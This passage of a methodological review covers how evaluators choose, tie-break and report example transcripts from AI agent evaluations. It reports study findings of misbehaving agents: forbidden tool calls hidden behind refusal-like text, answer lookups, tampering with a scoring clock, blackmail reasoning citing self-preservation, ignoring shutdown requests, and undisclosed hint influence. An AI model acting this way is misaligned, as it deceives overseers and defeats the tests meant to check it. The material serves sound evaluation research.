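The largest change was on MLE-Bench, where 34.2% of entries beat the median human competitor but only 13.3% earned a gold medal. This is the least surprising change, because fewer entries should pass a harder standard. The τ-bench result is more worrying, because both kinds of grader are meant to measure whether the agent did the job, yet switching between them reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

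The grading rule also determines which transcripts an author can present as successes. About 61% of the MLE-Bench entries that pass under the median rule fail under the gold rule, so one author's "typical success" could be a run that another author would call a failure.

### What other researchers found in released runs

In one reanalysis, Masters and colleagues used the data from *Mind the GAP*. The agent's text had counted as safe in 4,855 runs, but in 1,002 of them (20.6%) the agent had attempted a forbidden tool call, such as opening confidential patient records. Someone who read only the final messages would have seen almost nothing but refusals.

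Cartagena and Teixeira defined this mismatch first and made it their central finding. Masters and colleagues present their analysis as new, but only their pooled figure of 20.6% is. That figure depends on the mix of models and prompts in the experiment, and it gives more weight to models that refuse more often. Cartagena and Teixeira's breakdown by model and system prompt is more informative. Among runs with a safe text response, the share with a forbidden attempt ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that stressed safety to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 with a prompt that encouraged tool use.

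A second reanalysis covered MAESTRO, a set of runs by teams of agents. The median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run 11,586. Masters and colleagues suggest that the agents were wasting effort on coordination, though harder tasks could also explain why failed runs used more tokens.

Released outputs can also expose faults in the original test. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe a shared format and public database for evaluation results, which can include the output and tool calls from each run. They compared official results from HELM, a large collection of language model tests, with their own reruns. On one reasoning test, the official outputs of a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the reruns contained text and scored slightly above zero. A reader who saw only the official score would have thought the model had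 tried and failed.

These examples show what a release can reveal, but they are not typical. Masters and colleagues picked their cases from a wider search and report that most public agent releases keep only the final outputs. Even the *Mind the GAP* data they reused consists of labels and other fields, without the full environment behind each tool call.

### Log analysis and the τ-Bench errors

Log analysis is the study of the full record of what agents received, did and produced. Evaluators now have several tools for it. Inspect Scout runs programs over transcripts to extract recorded facts or have a model label behavior. Docent, from the research organization Transluce, lets people explore transcripts with a language model's help. Transect, which Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) built on Inspect Scout, shows a run's events, token use and behavior labels on one timeline, with links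 back to the transcript.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes 21,730 agent runs and uses Docent to study four of the benchmarks. Some agents looked up the answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. Others booked flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers also found a major bug in the software around the agents in one test, but the logs revealed it only after they had paid for the runs.

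Kirgis and colleagues give the most detailed example, using τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent must help a simulated airline customer, look up and change bookings, and follow a written policy. The researchers used logs from 13 models and began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two judge models read the transcripts with the policy and answer key, and the researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

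They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. A transcript marked as a failure on one of these tasks could show an agent doing its job correctly.

The researchers measured the share of tasks that an agent would complete on all five of five attempts. The average was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. Together, these figures imply that agents reliably completed less than 2% of the flawed ones:

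(0.208 × 50 − 0.400 × 25) / 25 ≈ 1.6%

Some of that rise comes from how the researchers searched for errors. They started from tasks that agents failed, and the judges were instructed to stop if a run had passed. This is a good way to find errors that lower scores, but it would miss a faulty answer key that let a bad run pass. The 25 errors are real, but 40.0% may still be too high or too low as a measure of ability.

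The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar overall scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in.

### Showing many outputs on one screen

Log tools help people find particular moments, whereas Reif and colleagues tried to show the spread of a whole set of outputs at once. The 13 researchers they interviewed had found other methods laborious. Before one of them could send prompts to a model automatically, she had her husband and a graduate student enter them by hand hundreds of times. Others read outputs in notebooks or plain text files and found long lists overwhelming.

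The resulting tool, GROVE, draws the outputs as a graph that reads from left to right. It splits each output into words and merges words that match or have similar meanings, unless they appear at very different positions in their sentences. Each output is a path through the graph. Shared phrases appear as large nodes where many paths meet, and the paths separate where the outputs differ. The original texts are also available in a list.

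Three tests with crowdsourced participants compared the graph with a plain list. The outputs were short descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game.

| Task | Participants analyzed | More accurate display | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 26 | List | 6 points |
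| Find differences between two prompts, 20 outputs each | 40 | List | 10 points |

People judged variety better with the graph and found details better with the list. Most liked the idea of having both, but Reif and colleagues didn't test a combined display. The graph also becomes unreadable when outputs are long and diverge early, which is true of most agent transcripts. It might work better on the sequence of tool calls than on the full text, but Reif and colleagues leave that to future work.

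### Privacy, leaked answers and trade secrets

Many developers and benchmark creators have reasons not to publish everything. One is privacy. *Soei* (2026) reports a search of 45 recorded sessions from one developer's coding agents, in which 16 contained text that looked like passwords or access keys. The agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and passed them into commands, so deleting the developer's messages would not have been enough. After a filter was applied before storage, no matches remained. But such filters recognize patterns, so they catch access keys more easily than personal details in ordinary sentences.

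Publishing runs can also spoil a benchmark, because transcripts often contain the tasks and sometimes the answers. Later models may train on them, and agents with internet access may look them up, as some did in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. A complete log may also reveal a developer's trade secrets, since it includes the system prompt and the design of the tools.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that anonymizing transcripts and letting only approved people read them (gated access) can together address all three concerns. They want developers to release logs from internal evaluations by default on these terms. A rollout card would support this by recording whether a release is full, redacted, gated or only a summary, and why.

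Gated access seems a reasonable compromise, but it gives up part of the original argument. The approved evaluators decide what everyone else learns, and the developer may decide who gets approved. Masters and colleagues had to leave two gated datasets out of their audit because they couldn't inspect them.

### Transcripts that nobody reads

The remaining objection is that there can be too much to read. Pilditch and colleagues used Transect to study one run in which Claude Opus 4.7 and its sub-agents produced almost 13 million tokens while writing a research paper. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need around 650 hours, or four months of full-time work, to finish it.

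Kirgis and colleagues reply that models can do most of the reading. They argue that recognizing a behavior in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that studying a few logs closely teaches more than paying for extra runs. A release can also be useful even if only a few people open it. The study in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) was possible only because two benchmark projects had published results for every task and agent. But public data can be hard to use when it is scattered across nested files, so the paper recommends adding one simple table with a row for each agent and task.

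When a model reads the transcripts, though, it also selects which ones people see. In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers had confirmed by hand as faulty, but also flagged 12 that they considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. Someone who relied on GPT-5 would have read a different set of transcripts from someone who relied on Claude. Human readers don't fully agree either. A team at Amazon checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were on the researchers' list.

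A search tool also gives its user many choices, including the judge, its instructions and the unit of text to label. Pilditch and colleagues warn that together these choices can lead to findings nobody can reproduce. A reader who checks 20 harmless runs for 50 behaviors should also expect about ten false alarms if the judge wrongly flags 1% of these checks, and might mistake any of them for a discovery.

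Transect records which judge made each decision and how consistent its answers were. In the run with 13 million tokens, a judge labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave the same research-activity label every time for 82% of them. It labeled only two outputs as forming hypotheses. Consistent labels can still be wrong, and Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that allowing one main label per output could have hidden some hypothesis formation.

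A full release also doesn't prevent cherry-picking. A critic can quote only the run that scored 9, and the developer can quote one of the twelve that scored 1. Masters and colleagues accept that rollout cards don't stop selective reporting. But when the whole pool is public, anyone can check that only one of the 20 runs scored 9 and that twelve scored 1. The developer could still have withheld runs, so the release needs to include the number of runs launched as well as the transcripts.

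## When scores tie and file order picks the transcript

A reader who has every run and knows the author's selection rule should be able to work out which transcript the author printed. Ties often make that impossible. In the example pool of 20 runs, twelve have the median score of 1, and three have a score of 2, the closest to the mean. The rule "We printed a run with the median score" therefore leaves twelve candidates. Which of them was printed may well have depended on the order in which a program read the files.

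### Why scores tie so often

Most judges give whole-number scores, and there are soon more runs than possible scores. With k possible scores and n runs, at least n/k of the runs must share a score. Dubois and colleagues scored each run of a hacking challenge as a pass or a fail, so at least five of the ten runs of every challenge tied. With a longer scale, fewer runs have to tie. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, rates the severity of failures from 1 to 10 instead of only marking actions as safe or dangerous.

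A wider scale helps only if judges use the extra scores. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts labeled for behavior such as cheating on a task. It then tested how well various models could spot that behavior by scoring transcripts from 0 to 10. The judges rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, although GPT-5 did better than o4-mini. A judge that uses only two of the eleven possible scores will give at least ten of 20 runs the same score.

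Runs with the same score can be very different. In one of METR's transcripts, an agent asked to make a program faster tampered with the clock that the scoring script read, so that the program would seem to run 1,000 times faster. The o4-mini judge missed this and gave the run a 0, the score for an honest run. An author picking an example of honest work from the runs that scored 0 could have printed this transcript.

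Medoids tie for other reasons. In a pool of two, both runs have the same average distance because each is compared only with the other. Identical runs also tie, as do runs that have nothing in common with any other run.

*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing which patch to submit after agents made four attempts at each of 500 software repairs. One method chose the patch whose changed lines overlapped most, on average, with those of the other patches. The top two patches tied on 16.5% to 47.4% of tasks, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

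### What common code does with a tie

Programs rarely warn anyone about a tie. The table gives the documented behavior of some common tools.

| Tool | What happens when values tie |
|---|---|
| `argmax` in NumPy, a numerical library for Python | Returns the first |
| Python's `max` | Returns the first |
| Python's `sorted` | Keeps tied items in their input order |
| NumPy's `sort` and `argsort`, default setting | Promises no order; a "stable" option keeps the input order |
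| A PostgreSQL database query sorted by score | Promises no order among rows with equal scores |

Small differences in code can change which transcript is shown. In Python, `max` returns the first of the tied runs, but sorting from lowest to highest and taking the last item returns the last. An author could describe either as "the highest-scoring run".

The median rule has the same problem. A program that uses NumPy's `argmin` to find the score closest to the median will pick the first of the twelve runs that score 1. One that sorts all 20 runs in Python and takes item 10, counting from zero, will pick the eleventh. A database query for a single run could return a different one when repeated, even if no score has changed.

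The first file may differ between two computers, because Python's `os.listdir` returns the names in a folder in arbitrary order. Sorting the names alphabetically makes the order consistent but puts "run_10" before "run_2".

Rounding can also hide a tie, because two average distances that should be equal may differ in their last digit. The program then picks a winner based on that difference. Chen and colleagues guard against this by letting a later attempt replace an earlier one only if its score is higher by more than a billionth.

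### When the order is harmless

Taking the first file does no harm if the order has nothing to do with the content. Suppose an author numbers 20 runs before launching them and gives them all the same prompt and settings, and no run affects another. Each transcript is then equally likely to get any number, which statisticians call exchangeability. If several runs tie, taking the lowest-numbered one gives each of them the same chance as a random draw would.

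Chen and colleagues rely on this argument when they break ties by choosing the attempt with the lowest number, which they note is independent of the patches. The argument holds for their design because they sampled the attempts separately and under the same settings.

Many other file orders are related to what the transcripts contain. If file names begin with the prompt variant, ties go to the first variant. If they begin with the temperature, ties go to the lowest setting, where behavior that appears in ordinary sampling can be missing. If first attempts come before retries, the order favors runs that didn't crash, which may be shorter or simpler.

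Runs also aren't exchangeable when a tool learns from earlier ones. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) describes an extension of the Bloom tool in which the model playing the user revises its strategy after each scored conversation. Taking the first of several tied conversations would favor those from before the simulated user had learned what worked on the target model.

### Refusals that finish first

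Listing tied transcripts by finishing time is especially risky because finishing time depends on what the model did. Suppose four of the twelve runs that score 1 are refusals and the other eight complete the task without the bad behavior. A refusal may take seconds and a full run several minutes, so the refusals come first in the list and the author prints one. The reader sees a model that refuses, although most of the tied runs completed the task. Choosing at random among the tied runs would produce a refusal only a third of the time.

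Repeating the test wouldn't help. If refusals always finish first, the author prints a refusal whenever the tied runs include one. If each of m tied runs has a chance q of being a refusal, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, by the earlier formula for finding at least one case.

| Share of tied runs that are refusals, on average | Random tie-break | First to finish of 3 | First to finish of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
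| 10% | 10% | 27% | 72% |
| 33% | 33% | 70% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Adding runs makes the bias worse, because more runs tie and at least one of them is more likely to be a quick refusal. If the model refuses with any regularity, an author who collects 200 runs and prints the first to finish at the median score will almost always print a refusal.

### Other rules in published work

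Chen and colleagues also tested a tie-break that uses information about the model's routing. Their models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One selection method used the overlap between patches and took the lowest-numbered attempt when scores tied. Another used the same overlap but broke ties by how closely each patch's pattern of experts matched the other patches' patterns.

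The two methods can differ only on tied tasks, so comparing them isolates the effect of the tie-break. Averaged over six combinations of model and reasoning setting, the first method solved 48.0% of tasks and the second 48.3%. The difference ranged from −0.2 to +0.8 percentage points. Choosing among the attempts at random solved 44.9%. Tied patches may often have contained the same changes, in which case it wouldn't matter which one the agent submitted. The transcripts could still have differed, since two agents can reach the same patch by very different routes.

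Skapars and Manino weigh the judge's score against the probability of the model's output when they choose one transcript per scenario. They describe ties as "broken by presence", meaning by the judge's score, but that rule chooses between ways of weighting the two measures. The probabilities mostly settle ties between individual transcripts, because they rarely match exactly. If several conversations score 10, the formula picks the one with the most probable output, provided that probability has any weight. This is reasonable for an author who wants plausible examples, but it tends to pass over unusual wording.

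Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, avoid always taking the first item by using arithmetic on the index numbers. They insert shutdown requests into recorded agent sessions, and they wanted outside judges to rate how much the results looked like tests. For each task, they needed one saved response to each of six versions of the request, which they call scenarios. They could choose from several models and from several positions in the session. For task i and scenario j, they took

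model (i + j) mod M, position (i + 7j) mod K

M is the number of models, K is the number of positions, and "mod" means the remainder after division. With seven models and ten positions, the six scenarios for task 0 use models 0 to 5 and positions 0, 7, 4, 1, 8 and 5. For task 1, each model and position number is one higher. If a record is missing, fixed fallback rules determine its replacement.

This spreads the choices out without looking at any transcript, and anyone can reproduce it without a random seed. But the model and position change along with the scenario, so Biyani and colleagues warn that differences between the scenarios' ratings can't be attributed to the wording of the request alone.

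They use a simpler rule for their replays of real developer sessions. When the same test appears more than once, they keep the first record without an error. This stops anyone from choosing a favorite among the repeats, but it would favor short responses if long ones were more likely to fail.

They also use a fixed order to break ties between labels. A judge model scores the possible reasons why an agent didn't stop, and if two reasons tie for the highest score, the one that comes first on a fixed list wins. "Task takes priority" is at the top, ahead of the reason that the request looked suspicious, so an exact tie between those two would always count as an agent putting its task above an instruction to stop. Such ties may be rare, because the scores are decimals between 0 and 1, but the list's order is plainly related to content.

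### A test with 80 interviews

The most thorough check of a tie-break comes from Chen and Ou's *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026). They were training a small model to draft education plans for children with disabilities. They had GPT-5.4 write 80 imaginary parent-teacher interviews and needed the best 25 for training and testing.

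Two special-education teachers rated how realistic each interview sounded, from 1 to 5. One gave 72 fives and the other gave 52, and neither used 1 or 2. Software lowered the ratings of interviews with flaws such as repeated openings. Chen and Ou then ranked the interviews by the lower of the two ratings and broke ties by the average. They went down the list and took 25, limiting how similar the chosen interviews could be.

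After the software's adjustments, 41 interviews had a 5 from both teachers, and so tied with an average of 5. The limits on similarity didn't exclude any of them, so the program took the first 25 in the order that GPT-5.4 had generated them.

Chen and Ou reran the selection under other rules and counted how many of the original 25 interviews remained.

| Change to the selection | Original interviews that remained |
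|---|---|
| Rank by the average rating first | 25 |
| Use only the stricter teacher's ratings | 23 |
| Don't lower ratings for flaws | 21 |
| Break ties at random, 1,000 times | 15.5 on average |
| Use only the more lenient teacher's ratings | 15 |
| Ignore ratings and draw from interviews without flaws | 10.4 on average |
| Reverse the order of tied interviews | 9 |
| Ignore ratings and draw from all 80 | 7.9 on average |

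The random tie-breaks kept between 13 and 19 of the original interviews in 95% of the draws. Two independent random draws of 25 from 41 would share about 15.2 interviews on average (25 × 25 / 41). Any two sets of 25 must share at least 9, and reversing the file order kept only 9, so it changed the set as much as possible. Both results mostly reflect the size of the tie rather than what the interviews contained.

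The subjects of the interviews are better evidence that the order mattered. The project covered six areas of child development, and the 41 tied interviews included four on sensory processing and four on self-care. None of these eight were among the 25 chosen. All six areas appeared in 91.8% of the random tie-breaks, and at least five appeared in every one. Ignoring the limits on similarity, a random choice of 25 from the 41 would miss both areas only about once in 7,400 tries. Generation order was therefore almost certainly related to subject, though nobody had intended this.

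Ten of the 25 interviews became the test set, so the project's main comparison with larger models didn't cover either area. Fifteen of the unused interviews did, but they had no expert-written answers to compare against.

The ratings still affected the selection, which included 25 interviews rated 5 by both teachers. A random draw from the interviews without flaws would have included an average of 16.6 such interviews. But Chen and Ou sensibly conclude that the teachers found nearly all the interviews realistic, and that the ratings don't rank them reliably.

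### Judges that compare two transcripts

Some evaluators avoid tied scores by showing a judge two transcripts and asking which has more of some quality, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did for realism. The judge has to pick one even if the two are about equal. Language models often have a position bias, favoring whichever transcript comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. File order can therefore still affect the choice if it determines which transcript the judge reads first.

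The result also depends on how the author organizes the comparisons. Suppose the twelve tied runs are equally good examples. The program compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on, always showing the current winner first.

| Chance that the judge picks the transcript shown first | First file wins overall | Last file wins overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 0.05% | 50% |
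| 60% | 0.4% | 40% |
| 90% | 31% | 10% |

Even an unbiased judge gives the last file a 50% chance of being picked, because it has to win only once, while the first file has to win eleven times. A mild bias toward the transcript shown first still leaves the last file far ahead. For every run to have an equal chance, the second file would have to win its first comparison one time in two, the third one time in three, and the twelfth one time in twelve.

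A better design compares every pair in both orders and counts a win only if the judge picks the same transcript both times. For twelve runs, this takes 132 comparisons. This design treats the files evenly, but agreement between the two orders doesn't prove that the judge's choice depends on content. A judge that ignores content and picks the first-shown transcript with probability b will still pick the same transcript both times with probability 2b(1 − b), which is 50% with no bias, 48% when b is 60%, and 18% when b is 90%. Many of the wins could therefore be noise, and two runs can still finish with the same number of wins.

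### Choosing a tie-break

The best default for illustrating a behavior is to break ties at random, with a seed that is fixed in advance and published, as for any random draw. Each tied run then has an equal chance of being picked, whatever order the files are in. The author also has to publish the order of the list, because the same seed will usually pick a different run if the list is reordered. Sorting the list by a run number assigned before launch solves this problem.

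A second criterion makes sense if the author has a reason for it, such as choosing the run closest to the median length so that the example is not unusually short. It needs to add information the first criterion lacks, which the average in Chen and Ou's ranking does not. A second criterion also biases the choice. Choosing the shortest tied run "for readability", for example, would favor refusals, just as ordering by finishing time does. Averaging several readings by the same judge can also separate tied runs, but if the runs really are equal, the judge's random errors will decide between them. Any of these criteria can still leave a tie, so the author needs a random draw as a last step.

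Reporting the number of tied runs takes almost no effort. From "one of 12 runs with the median score," readers learn how many runs the rule allowed the author to choose from, though reporting this doesn't remove any bias in how the author picked that one.

Rerunning the selection under other orders can reveal such a bias. A quick first check is to reverse the list. If the same transcript comes out, the order probably didn't decide the choice. For a single printed transcript, the author can also look at all the tied runs, since the example has only twelve. Larger sets require simulation. Chen and Ou sampled 1,000 selections because there are about 100 billion ways to choose 25 interviews from 41. The author should compare the content of the resulting selections as well as count the items they share, because the missing subjects revealed the problem with the interviews.

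In the example with four refusals, an author could put all of this in a caption: "We drew this run at random from the 12 tied at the median score, using seed 7 and a list in launch order. Four of the 12 are refusals."

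## Whether the choice changes what later analysis finds

A selection rule, including a tie-break, matters only if the transcripts it chooses between would have led to different conclusions. An evaluator with 20 runs of each scenario may send only one per scenario to a judge or to a researcher who studies the model's reasoning, or may use only that one to compare models. The differences between runs may average out over many scenarios, in which case any run will do, or a different choice could have produced a different finding.

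If the evaluator chooses transcripts at random, the differences between runs average out, but only over many scenarios. On a single task, the choice of run can change which model scores higher. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that do office work in business software, a Qwen model beat a Gemini model 0.80 to 0.10 on the first run and lost 0.10 to 0.70 on the third.

The noise is smaller over the 500 tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used. With one of their two agent frameworks, a score based on one run per task had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The scores of two equally good agents would therefore differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time, and published improvements are often no larger than that.

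Using four times as many tasks would halve this noise, but it would not reduce the bias from a selection rule that favors a certain kind of run, because the same bias affects every task.

### Flagged transcripts that turn out to be harmless

Evaluators who want to study harmful runs often let a judge find them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are truly harmful. The judge catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20. That makes about 29 flags, of which only 31% are real. In general, if r is the true rate, s the share of harmful runs that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, then

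share of flags that are real = s·r / [s·r + f·(1 − r)]

The same judge does much better when the behavior is common.

| Truly harmful, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |

An author who prints one flagged transcript will probably read it first and notice if it's a false alarm, but a program that analyzes all 29 won't notice which ones are. If the model mentions self-preservation in 60% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones, an analysis of the flagged transcripts would put the figure for harmful runs at about 22%, because it would count the false alarms as harmful. For 90% of the flags to be correct at this base rate, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 1,000.

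Audits have found false alarms on this scale. For *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person who couldn't see the judge's verdicts checked 300 generated texts for sensitive diagnoses. The judge had missed none, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts (37%) were wrong. In 15 of those 19, the judge had cited only symptoms as evidence. When it cited more than symptoms, its positive verdicts were right 88% of the time. The false alarms were therefore not a random sample of harmless texts, and anyone who studied the flagged texts would have seen far too many lists of symptoms.

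Mohl and colleagues had people check the work of judges that looked for flaws in agent tests. Their reweighted figures imply that the share of GPT-5.4's flags that were real was about 61% for guessable answers, 39% for answers visible to the tested model, and 17% for broken tools. Some of the disagreements between people and judges were about strictness. People tended to rate ambiguous cases as "potential" flaws, and the judges often rated them higher. Averaging two judges' scores and rounding down raised the share of visible-answer flags that were real from 39% to about 66%, but lowered the share of true cases caught from 70% to 39%.

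Flags were much more reliable in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. People who checked flagged runs from three benchmarks agreed with 87% of 49 flags on one, all 31 on another and 94% of 36 on the third. Two of the three checks concerned failures to follow instructions, which were common in failed runs, so the formula would predict fewer false alarms. The researchers didn't measure how many cases the judge missed.

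### Why the highest scores are usually too high

Even when a flag is correct, the score attached to it tends to be too high. A judge's score combines the run's true severity with some error, and the run with the highest score is likely to be one where the error happened to push the score up. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its average size when software picks the best-scoring of K candidates:

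overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ_K is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.87 for 20 draws. If the scores of 20 runs have a standard deviation of 2 and 60% of their variance reflects real differences, the top score will be too high by about 0.4 × 2 × 1.87, or 1.5 points. This estimate is rough for scores on a scale of 1 to 10, which rarely follow a bell curve.

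A cutoff has a similar effect even if nobody picks the maximum. If runs have a true severity of 5.5, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold is 7, about 16% of the runs will pass, with an average score of 7.8.

Skapars and Manino published figures that fit this pattern. They had Gemma 4 score transcripts for encouragement of self-harm and kept one run per scenario, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore the same transcripts. They report the average score as a percentage, called behavior presence.

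| How the transcript was obtained | Gemma 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, one of 8 runs kept | 51.0% | 44.3% |
| G-PAIR, one of 7 runs kept | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| TokenBias, one of several runs kept | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| BEAST-in, one run only | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| FLRT, one run only | 33.5% | 33.4% |

The names in the table are methods for drawing out the behavior. Scores fell where Gemma's ratings had helped pick the transcript and barely moved where there was only one run. The drop could come from selecting transcripts that Gemma had scored too high by chance. Skapars and Manino attribute it to Sonnet grading the stronger methods more harshly, which could also be true. Having Gemma score the selected transcripts again would help separate the two explanations, because the new scores would reflect the same standards without repeating the random errors in the first ones.

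A judge asked to pick the worst run of each scenario may also pick the wrong one, because its scores can agree well with people's across scenarios and still rank runs within a scenario poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad.

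When a judge scored each answer separately, picking the highest-scored answer gave only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have given, partly because two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. When the judge compared two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, against 21% for separate scores on the same pairs. About 7% of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. The answers also came from different models and settings, so the results may not apply exactly to repeated runs of one model.

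A transcript labeled "the most severe of 20 runs" may therefore be close to a random draw. The selection would then change later findings less than its author expects, but the label would mislead anyone who relied on it.

### One pool, several results

Skapars and Manino keep one run per scenario, which they choose by weighing the judge's score against output probability. Their weighting shows how much a reported result can depend on the selection rule. Each run t has a behavior presence s(t) and an output probability p(t), the average probability that the unmodified model assigns to the tokens in its replies.

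Software first rescales both measures within each scenario, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

ŝ(t) = [s(t) − min s] / [max s − min s]

It does the same for p(t) to get p̂(t), then picks the run that maximizes

w · ŝ(t) + (1 − w) · p̂(t)

The weight w runs from 0, where only probability counts, to 1, where only the behavior counts. For each value of w, Skapars and Manino average the unscaled measures of the selected runs over all scenarios.

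A made-up scenario with three runs shows what the weight does.

| Run | Presence | Output probability | ŝ | p̂ | Picked when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 56% | 0 | 1 | below 0.33 |
| B | 50% | 54% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 to 0.6 |
| C | 90% | 48% | 1 | 0 | above 0.6 |

The same three runs can therefore yield a reported presence of 10%, 50% or 90%. The weighted sum can also make a run impossible to select. If B's output probability were 51% instead of 54%, B would not be selected at any value of w, although it would still be the middle run on both measures. Rescaling also has a drawback, because it makes a trivial gap between runs in one scenario as large as a huge gap in another.

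To avoid an arbitrary weight, Skapars and Manino usually choose the value of w that gives the highest average presence while keeping the average output probability at or above a reference level. The reference is the probability that ordinary sampling reaches when its selection favors the behavior most. This rule is clear and makes their comparison between methods fairer than taking every method's worst transcripts would.

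The number of runs to choose from still matters. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B under ordinary sampling, the average presence of self-harm encouragement was 23.5% with one run per scenario, which reflects what an ordinary run does. The average rose to 46.8% with one run kept out of five, and to 51.0% with one kept out of eight, which reflects roughly the worst of the eight.

Selection can also create a finding about a property nobody selected for. In a separate experiment, Skapars and Manino kept the run with the highest presence and ignored probability. The more runs they chose from, the less probable the selected text became. Extra runs can't change how a model writes, and they correctly attribute the decline to selection, since the runs with the most extreme behavior tend to be less probable.

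### Explaining a decision from one chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Researchers often read one to find out why the model acted as it did. Macar and colleagues consider this inadequate for causal claims, and their blackmail experiment shows why. Some of the transcripts contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and someone who read one of these transcripts could easily conclude that the wish to survive caused the blackmail.

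To test such explanations, they compared the outcomes of continuations with and without a given sentence. Because the model often made the same point again after a sentence was removed, they kept resampling until the idea stayed out. Self-preservation was the easiest kind of content to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Removing it changed the distribution of outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, a measure that is zero for identical distributions. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of 3 or 4 percentage points. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had more effect.

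An analyst with one transcript might edit it by hand instead of resampling. Macar and colleagues found that the two methods give different results. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model itself had produced at that point. Sentences that did not come from the model changed the blackmail rate little, while some resampled sentences eliminated blackmail.

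In the experiment with hinted exam questions, the model, a version of DeepSeek R1, never mentioned the hint, so even a careful reader of one transcript would have found no sign of its influence. Macar and colleagues copied longer and longer portions of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers from each point. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence, so the hint seems to have slightly influenced many steps of the reasoning.

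These experiments are strong evidence that one unresampled transcript can't support a causal claim. They are weaker evidence that the choice of transcript matters, because Macar and colleagues didn't compare different ways of choosing the starting transcripts. They also chose cases where there was an effect for resampling to detect, including 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. They describe their finding on self-preservation as a null result from reading text, and it can't rule out a motive that the text doesn't express.

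Resampling removes only part of the uncertainty. If an analyst starts from K transcripts and resamples each one m times, the variance of the estimated average effect is

σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(K·m)

where σ_b is how much the true effect varies between transcripts and σ_w is the noise in a single resample. More resamples shrink only the second term. With σ_b at 10 percentage points, σ_w at 50 and 2,000 resamples in total, the standard error depends heavily on how the analyst spreads them.

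| Starting transcripts | Resamples of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 10.1 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |

The hiring study, which had 500 transcripts for each version of a resume, used a design like the one in the bottom row. Macar and colleagues resampled only once from each sentence and grouped similar sentences. They found, for example, that describing the candidate as overqualified pushed the model toward rejection. Counting which sentences accompany rejections would not have been useful. "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a rejection 99% of the time, but the earlier reasoning has already determined the decision by then.

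### A study in which choosing made no difference

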